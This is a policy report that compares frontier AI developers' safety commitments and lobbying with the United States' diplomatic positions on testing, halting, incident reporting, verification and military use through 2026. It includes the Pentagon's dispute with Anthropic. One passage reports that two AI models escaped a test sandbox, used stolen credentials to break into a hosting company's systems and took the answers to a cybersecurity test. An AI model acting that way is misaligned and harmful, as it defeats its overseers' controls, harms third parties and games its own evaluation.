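# When AI companies' safety commitments differ from their home government's diplomatic position

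## What counts as a gap between a company and its government?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, Zhipu.ai in China and Mistral AI in France. Many of these companies have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, limit, release or withhold their models. The positions a government supports when it deals with other states over AI may differ from what its companies have promised. In September 2026, for instance, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for common safeguards while the White House science adviser rejected any new global governance structure, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*.

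In this report, a gap is a difference between what a company has committed to and what its home government supports internationally on one specific question. Companies and governments each state their views in several ways, and some count for more than others.

### The Seoul commitments

The most widely shared set of company promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine had their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United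 Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). More organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document that sets risk thresholds for a company's models and explains what the company will do when a model reaches one. Under the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It defines the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, gives specific examples, and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. It explains which safeguards it will use, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting the model's trained parameters from theft. When a model reaches a threshold,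 the company continues work on it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets a risk threshold at the point where a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model has reached it. The company adds safeguards and tests again. It can release the model if the safeguards work, but it has promised to stop if nothing it tries brings the risk back down.

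That last promise is strong, but much of the rest is loose. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It must describe "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking its work, so a company could comply by saying that they don't. The commitments don't require companies to report accidents to a government, and they don't mention military use. In the UK government announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

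The text also says that companies should define thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and that the thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. So a government's diplomacy can directly affect a company's safety framework, at least on paper, and if a government joins no agreement on severe risks, its companies have no such agreement to align with. The commitments define a home government by the location of a company's headquarters. That works for most signatories but fits Google DeepMind badly, since it is based in London and has an American parent. A better general test is which government has the most legal power over the developer, which is usually the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

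### How much weight a company's statement carries

An adopted policy carries the most weight because the company has published it in its own name, its staff are supposed to follow it, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, and a company's signature on the Seoul commitments. A chief executive's speech carries less weight. Chief executives can get policies changed, so their speeches are decent evidence of where a company is heading, but a speech sets up no procedure and the executive may soften it in the next interview. A statement that employees sign as individuals carries even less weight because it binds nobody, even when the signatories include the people who run the company.

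Lobbying is the weakest form of commitment. A company that asks officials for a rule has not promised to follow it if they refuse to adopt it, and outsiders rarely see everything the company asked for. But lobbying may well be better evidence than a speech of what the company wants from the state. If a foreign government found a company lobbying against the company's own published policy, it would have good reason to discount that policy.

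In July 2026, OpenAI had statements in circulation at all four levels. In its adopted policy, it pledges to pause development at the highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Its chief scientist and chief research officer signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (the use of AI to produce better AI). Altman also said he had raised the need for pacing with White House officials.

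These statements point roughly the same way, but they would commit OpenAI to quite different things. In the policy, OpenAI promises to stop alone, at a line it drew itself. The employees start from the premise that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask Washington to help create a way for all of them to slow together. They do not ask any company to slow down now. In his podcast remark, Altman named no line and hedged with "may". The policy does not show how doubtful some of OpenAI's own senior staff seem to be about stopping alone, and a reader who saw only the employees' statement would mistake a request to the government for a promise by the company.

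The levels also overlap. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented beside the statement that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and the website marks all such comments as personal. Yet Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. A day after the statement was published, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies had endorsed it. Such an endorsement raises a staff statement to about the level of an executive's speech, because it adds the company's name but no procedure that anyone could check.

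### How a state takes a position

A government's diplomatic position is what it says, signs, votes for or refuses in dealings with other states. Signatures and votes are public and easy to compare across countries, but most international declarations on AI are not legally binding, and a signature covers the whole text, including paragraphs the government cares little about. Refusals are harder to interpret because a government may reject a text whose safety provisions it considers too strong or too weak, or may object to a passage that has nothing to do with safety. Ministers give reasons in speeches, but they choose those reasons with an audience in mind.

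Positions also need dates, because a gap can open when a government changes its position and a company keeps its own. On the final day of the Seoul summit, 27 nations and the European Union agreed a ministerial statement that aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The United States and Britain were among them and China was not, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Nine months later, in Paris, China signed the summit declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Both countries had changed governments in between, but the American companies that had signed safety commitments in Seoul were still signatories.

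### One question at a time

A company and its government can agree on one safety question and disagree on another, so it is more useful to compare them question by question than to judge whether they differ overall. Five questions cover most of what governments and companies argue about: testing before release, halting development, reporting incidents, verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping a promise without taking its word), and military use. On each question, the company's most authoritative statement is compared with the government's position at the same date to see whether the company goes further, less far, or in a different direction. They go in different directions when both want something but not the same thing, as when a company favours tests for weapons risks and its government favours tests for political bias. If either has taken no position, no gap is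 recorded, because silence doesn't count as opposition.

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 is a good test case because the signatures there are misleading. France hosted the summit with India as co-host, and it produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The list of signatories that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with the text includes 58 states, among them China, France and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission.

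Very little in the declaration bears on the five questions. It commends the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there. It does not require anyone to test models, halt their development or report incidents, and it provides no means of verification. It touches on military use only by listing humanitarian law among subjects for "global reflection". Most of the rest concerns access to AI, energy, jobs and sustainable development. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign. China's signature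 therefore shows that Beijing was willing to join a broad statement of principles, but it reveals hardly anything about what Beijing would accept on testing or halting.

The United States did not formally explain its refusal, so its reasons must be inferred from press reports and Vice President JD Vance's speech. CSIS noted reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of those is an objection to safety measures, but Vance's speech came closer to one. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he says he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, warns that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and argues that restricting AI's development now would paralyse a promising technology. He left room for some international rules, asking for regimes that foster AI rather than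 strangle it.

Britain gave a different reason for not signing. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the "harder questions" of national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In July 2025, a minister gave the same explanation, in almost the same words, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

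Not everyone believed the official reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text, and Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether it was just trying to please President Trump and American investors. Downing Street denied following Washington. The government repeated its official reason, but this shows that it had settled on a position more than it shows why. Britain also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which is better evidence of its motive because signing them would be odd if it had shared the reported American dislike of environmental language. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the priority it had claimed. A wish to please Washington may still have played some part.

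Anthropic published a statement calling the summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted more attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, to the technology's growing security risks, and to the economic disruption it expected. On security, it asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems acting autonomously, including through third-party evaluators. Anthropic was commenting on the summit as a whole and did not say whether states should have signed the declaration. The following comparison sets its statement against the position of its home government.

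| Question | Anthropic, February 2025 | United States in Paris | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Had promised in Seoul to assess models before release; wanted governments to help measure severe risks | General opposition to "excessive regulation"; no stated view on testing | Company probably goes further |
| Halting | Had promised in Seoul to stop if it could not keep risk below its threshold | Opposed restricting development now | Company goes further |
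| Incident reporting | No request in its statement | No stated view | Nothing to compare |
| Verification | Wanted enforced transparency and outside evaluators | General opposition to "excessive regulation"; no stated view on verification | Company probably goes further |
| Military use | Wanted to stop authoritarian states gaining military dominance through AI; proposed no limits for democracies | Wanted to keep the American lead; proposed no limits | No clear gap |

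The word "probably" appears twice because the American entries in those rows are based on a general attitude to regulation, not a stated view of the question. The halting row is firmer, although it still compares a company's promise about its own models with a government's view of rules for everyone. On rivalry with authoritarian states, Anthropic and the White House both wanted the United States or its allies to stay ahead, and both saw control of advanced chips as one way to achieve that.

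Anthropic's complaint about the neglect of security risks was closer to the British government's explanation than to anything in Vance's speech. The two matched only partly, because Anthropic named measures it wanted and the British spokesperson did not. Still, judging countries' positions on safety by signatures alone would group Britain with the United States and rank both behind China, even though Britain's stated objection was that the text did too little on security.

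Signatures can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026 the United States signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, along with the rest of the G7 and China. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) records that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Washington's opposition to binding international rules had not changed in the year after Paris, although its signatures alone would suggest that it had moved towards international rules.

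## Where do American developers ask for more than Washington accepts?

In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked G7 leaders for a US-led international coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Four months earlier, Kratsios had repeated in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Over the six months after the G7 request, some of these companies asked for considerably more. The White House moved closer to their position on a few points of domestic policy but refused most of what they wanted internationally.

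### From Évian to "Pacing the Frontier"

The three executives attended a closed lunch on 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Few details are public. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes its account of Amodei's remarks to an anonymous source who spoke to CNBC, and Altman's words to an OpenAI briefing for reporters. Amodei reportedly told the heads of state that their countries should cooperate on structured access to frontier models (letting approved users run a model under controlled conditions), on trade in chips and other critical components, and on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence work. He wanted to exclude China. Altman asked for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate.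 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also addressed the meeting, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could play a lead role on standards.

This proposal suited American interests about as well as an international structure could, since it put Washington in charge, excluded its main rival and centred on national security. The administration still took a different line eight days later. At the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global governance framework. So Washington was willing to lead other countries on AI investment and invention, but the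 executives wanted a coalition that would also set standards for testing models.

In a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to the nations and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries that wanted the best American models would have a reason to accept the standards. That bargain works only if someone can withhold the models from countries that break the rules. The US government is the obvious candidate, so Altman's forum needed Washington to help enforce its rules as well as endorse it.

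By the end of July, the subject had shifted from standards to the speed of AI development, and more than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for US help in building tools to pace automated AI development. Nolan reported that the signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* quotes their warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it.

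OpenAI had recently disclosed a security breach that made the warning somewhat more credible. Two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them.

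The employees' request to Washington was modest, because a government can support the development of tools without agreeing to slow anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. OpenAI's statement of support, which Mowshowitz reproduced, was similarly cautious. The company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead.

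### The September slowdown proposals

Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) dates to 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for coming to this view. AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed him. He thought that a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

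Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outside testers the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The testers would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

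He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. The main legal obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He also wanted the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

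Amodei ranked the possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. It would be harder to agree that every country's models must pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks before release, possibly under a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. His emphasis had changed since Évian, where he had reportedly wanted to keep China out of the coalition, although a country can belong to an alliance and still sign treaties with the alliance's rivals.

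Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, and wrote that it does not mean stopping training or technical progress. The more ambitious parts of his plan depend heavily on Washington. Anthropic can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it can't safely agree on limits with its rivals unless the government allows it, and only the government can make a treaty with Beijing.

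Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He welcomed federal safety standards for advanced AI, but thought OpenAI could start work on safety before Congress passed a law or exempted the industry from antitrust rules. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said development needed to slow. The agreement among three bitter competitors was unusual, but ABC News named competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on it.

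### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

On 22 September, a day before the executives spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to be "very careful".

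France convened the Security Council meeting the next day. Altman spoke in the chamber, and Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appeared by video. Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to "establish common standards" for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. These requests support one another, because a state that has promised to keep its models from helping with biological weapons can't show that it has kept the promise unless others can measure what the models can do, and the measurements mean little if each country uses a different test.

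Amodei then promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe, but he added that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. The promise includes no number and leaves Anthropic to judge what is necessary, which was also the weakness of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace.

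Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share those reports. For example, a company whose model had escaped its test environment could warn others before they ran a similar test. He said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him urging competing countries to cooperate, as they had over powerful technologies in the past.

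He also said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before, would do so again, and did not believe it was in a race that prevented this. Yet OpenAI had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose premise is that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. An official who opposed international rules could reasonably ask why they were necessary if companies could slow down whenever they chose. Amodei's better answer was that one company's restraint does nothing about the models that others build.

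Kratsios replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. Britain and France both favoured common international rules, and China objected to technology blocs. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, contrasted with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

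The disagreement in the chamber was narrower than the headlines suggested. The clear conflict was over a new international standards body and any agreed limit on the pace of development. Kratsios rejected a pause, which neither executive had proposed. He also rejected a new governance structure, but a shared ban on AI-made biological weapons would not strictly require one, and states could write common tests through existing bodies or agree to use the same tests. It is unclear from Kratsios's reported words what Washington would accept on biological weapons and the exchange of incident reports.

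### The administration's reasons

Trump's most direct reason was competition with China, and it is a serious one. If the United States slows down under an agreement and China secretly does not, the United States loses its lead and gets no extra safety in return. Amodei accepts much of this: he opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he acknowledges that China's cooperation would be difficult to get and its compliance hard to check. But he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. Whether he is right depends on how large the American lead is and whether inspectors could detect cheating before the cheater had gained much. Trump's remark that the country leads "by a lot" arguably supports Amodei's argument, because a country with a long lead can lose some of it and still be ahead.

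The administration also distrusts global bodies as such. Kratsios objected to new global structures, and Trump rejected global regulation outright. A body that set binding standards for frontier AI would give other states a say over a mostly American industry, and Washington would have reason to resist that even if it agreed with every standard. This objection is weaker against the forum Altman proposed, since the United States would lead it. Helberg's speech suggests that the administration was troubled by the purpose of such a forum as well as by who would belong to it.

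Officials have worried too that restrictions would protect established companies from newer ones, as Vance argued in his Paris speech in 2025.

### What the White House accepted afterwards

Six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the accord's terms, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), a company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent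 board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

The Accord's provisions for outside checking are fairly close to what Amodei had asked for. In a later essay he wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, although an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than one who works in its offices. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, and that his vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord's text allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported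 that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration also shifted its foreign policy slightly in September, when it agreed on an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei applauded the step. Washington could accept the hotline without contradicting what Kratsios had told the Council, because a hotline between two governments neither creates a global body nor limits development.

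Trump's language softened in the autumn and then hardened again. Shortly before the UN meetings he was still calling fears about AI a "hoax". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if by guardrails he meant measures like the Accord, which companies adopt voluntarily. Neither remark committed the United States to anything new with other states.

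Anthropic's requests kept growing. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Meanwhile, he said, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

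Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, so Anthropic was asking the government to impose a wait at least four times as long as its own. A company that fears losing ground to its rivals might reasonably accept a long wait only if they must wait too. Critics were less sympathetic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the new pledge, he changed the 50 to 85. Anthropic called its own waiting period an experiment and a small first step, which seems about right.

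### Divisions among the companies

Washington could also point out that American AI companies disagree with one another. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and found that their most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

Among American developers, Anthropic wants to give government the most power. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Anthropic would give this power to a new agency. It also favours global coordination through a standards body that could pause or slow the release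 of models, which is almost exactly what Kratsios rejected.

OpenAI is more cautious and wants the government to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office, as its central testing body, but does not address whether the center should be able to stop a release. Altman told the Council that governments must help make the most important decisions about AI. Whether to release a dangerous model is surely one of those decisions, but OpenAI's policy leaves open what role the government should have in it.

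Google's proposal would leave even more to companies. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would submit its own certification to a new organisation funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Google distinguishes this from giving officials the power to block a model at their discretion. Established audit firms would check each company every year, at first mainly on whether it had followed its own stated process, so a company with a lax process could pass by following it. Google's position abroad is less clear, because Hassabis joined the call at Évian while the company's policy paper concentrates on governance in America.

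Microsoft's main statement dates from 2023. It proposed that a new regulator license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them, and that developers notify the government before large training runs. As written, this goes well beyond anything the Trump administration has accepted. But Microsoft published it before the Seoul summit and under a different president, and the company has not signed the Accord. The proposal may therefore not reflect what Microsoft would lobby for in 2026.

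Meta's position is closest to the White House's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. He proposes that companies lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would see a dangerous capability earlier than they would under a review at the end, and the testing would not delay the launch, but they would have no fixed point at which to refuse it. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Zuckerberg's statement discusses cooperation between the companies and the US government but not international cooperation. They also found that it does not mention external audits, though Meta accepted these in principle when it signed the Accord. Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows disagreement within the company on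 at least some of this.

xAI is the hardest to place. Musk joined the September calls to slow down and signed the Accord, but a remark by a chief executive and a voluntary pledge shared with five other companies reveal little about which international rules xAI would support.

### Speeches and lobbying

Anthropic has asked for less in its lobbying than in its speeches. In October, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to stop any model whose risks were unacceptable. That power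 is much broader, because a risk can be unacceptable long before anyone can prove to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent.

Two other provisions of the draft raise similar doubts. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, although Pielemeier and colleagues found that, of the five companies, Anthropic had publicly proposed the most detailed plans for keeping evaluators independent, including assigning them to companies at random. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In public, Anthropic opposes such overrides unless the federal law at least matches the standards in its own proposal. The company said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

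Anthropic may ask for more in public than it really wants, or it may have trimmed its bill to what it thought this Congress might pass and this president might sign. The draft doesn't show which, and Amodei's stronger November outline came only after the backlash. Either way, it matters to a foreign government that Anthropic's position was further from Washington's in Amodei's essays and his speech to the Security Council than in the legal text the company had put in front of lawmakers.

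The table below compares what each company had asked governments to do by the end of November 2026 with what Washington had accepted. It uses requests rather than promises because all six companies had made the same promises in the Seoul commitments, including one to stop in extreme cases. Where a company has not stated an international position, the table uses its domestic proposals as evidence of its position.

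| Question | Washington's position | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary controls at home; no global regulation | Further: compulsory tests and a power to block | Further: international standards and a federal testing body | Somewhat further: certification before major releases | Further in 2023: licences | About equal: testing during training, no review before release | About equal: signed the Accord |
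| Slowing or halting | Rejects a pause and leaves pace to companies | Further: legal speed limits | Somewhat further: tools for pacing, with no stated power to halt | No clear company position | Further in 2023: a regulator could refuse a licence | Equal: opposes delay | Further, but only in Musk's remarks |
| Incident reporting | Hotline with China | Further: evaluators inside every frontier company would report incidents | Further: secure channels among governments and companies | No clear position | No clear position | No international position | No clear position |
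| Verification | Voluntary outside audits at home | Further: compulsory embedded evaluators and international verification | Further: audits required by law | Somewhat further: annual audits | Further in 2023: outside tests tied to licences | Equal under the Accord; less far in Zuckerberg's statement | Equal under the Accord |
| International standards body | Rejects new global governance structures | Further | Further | Further, judging by Hassabis at Évian | No clear position | No stated position | No clear position |

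## Can the US government override a company's limits?

The US government can reject the international rules that American AI developers ask for, and it also has some power over the promises they have already made. A company may forbid a use the government wants, as Anthropic did with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, or it may be ready to release a model the government wants to hold back. Both happened in the first half of 2026, and the government was much better at holding back a model than at making a company drop a limit.

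### Anthropic's two military limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers were looser than those for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

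In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect people, because AI makes it possible to watch them in ways existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

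The Pentagon's case was mainly about who should decide. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. That is a respectable principle in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also objected on practical grounds. He said the company had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical during a war.

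The limits were weaker than the dispute over them suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. Foreign governments could therefore rely on these limits only if they trusted the Pentagon to respect them.

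### The Pentagon's measures and the court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February and made two threats. He would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

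Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It was the first American company to be designated, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two statutes, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems, and section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

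In San Francisco, Lin first suspended the measures under her jurisdiction and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. The Pentagon's justification changed during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later relied instead on the risk that it might supply a sabotaged update. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

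The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court declined in April to pause that designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk covered by the statute.

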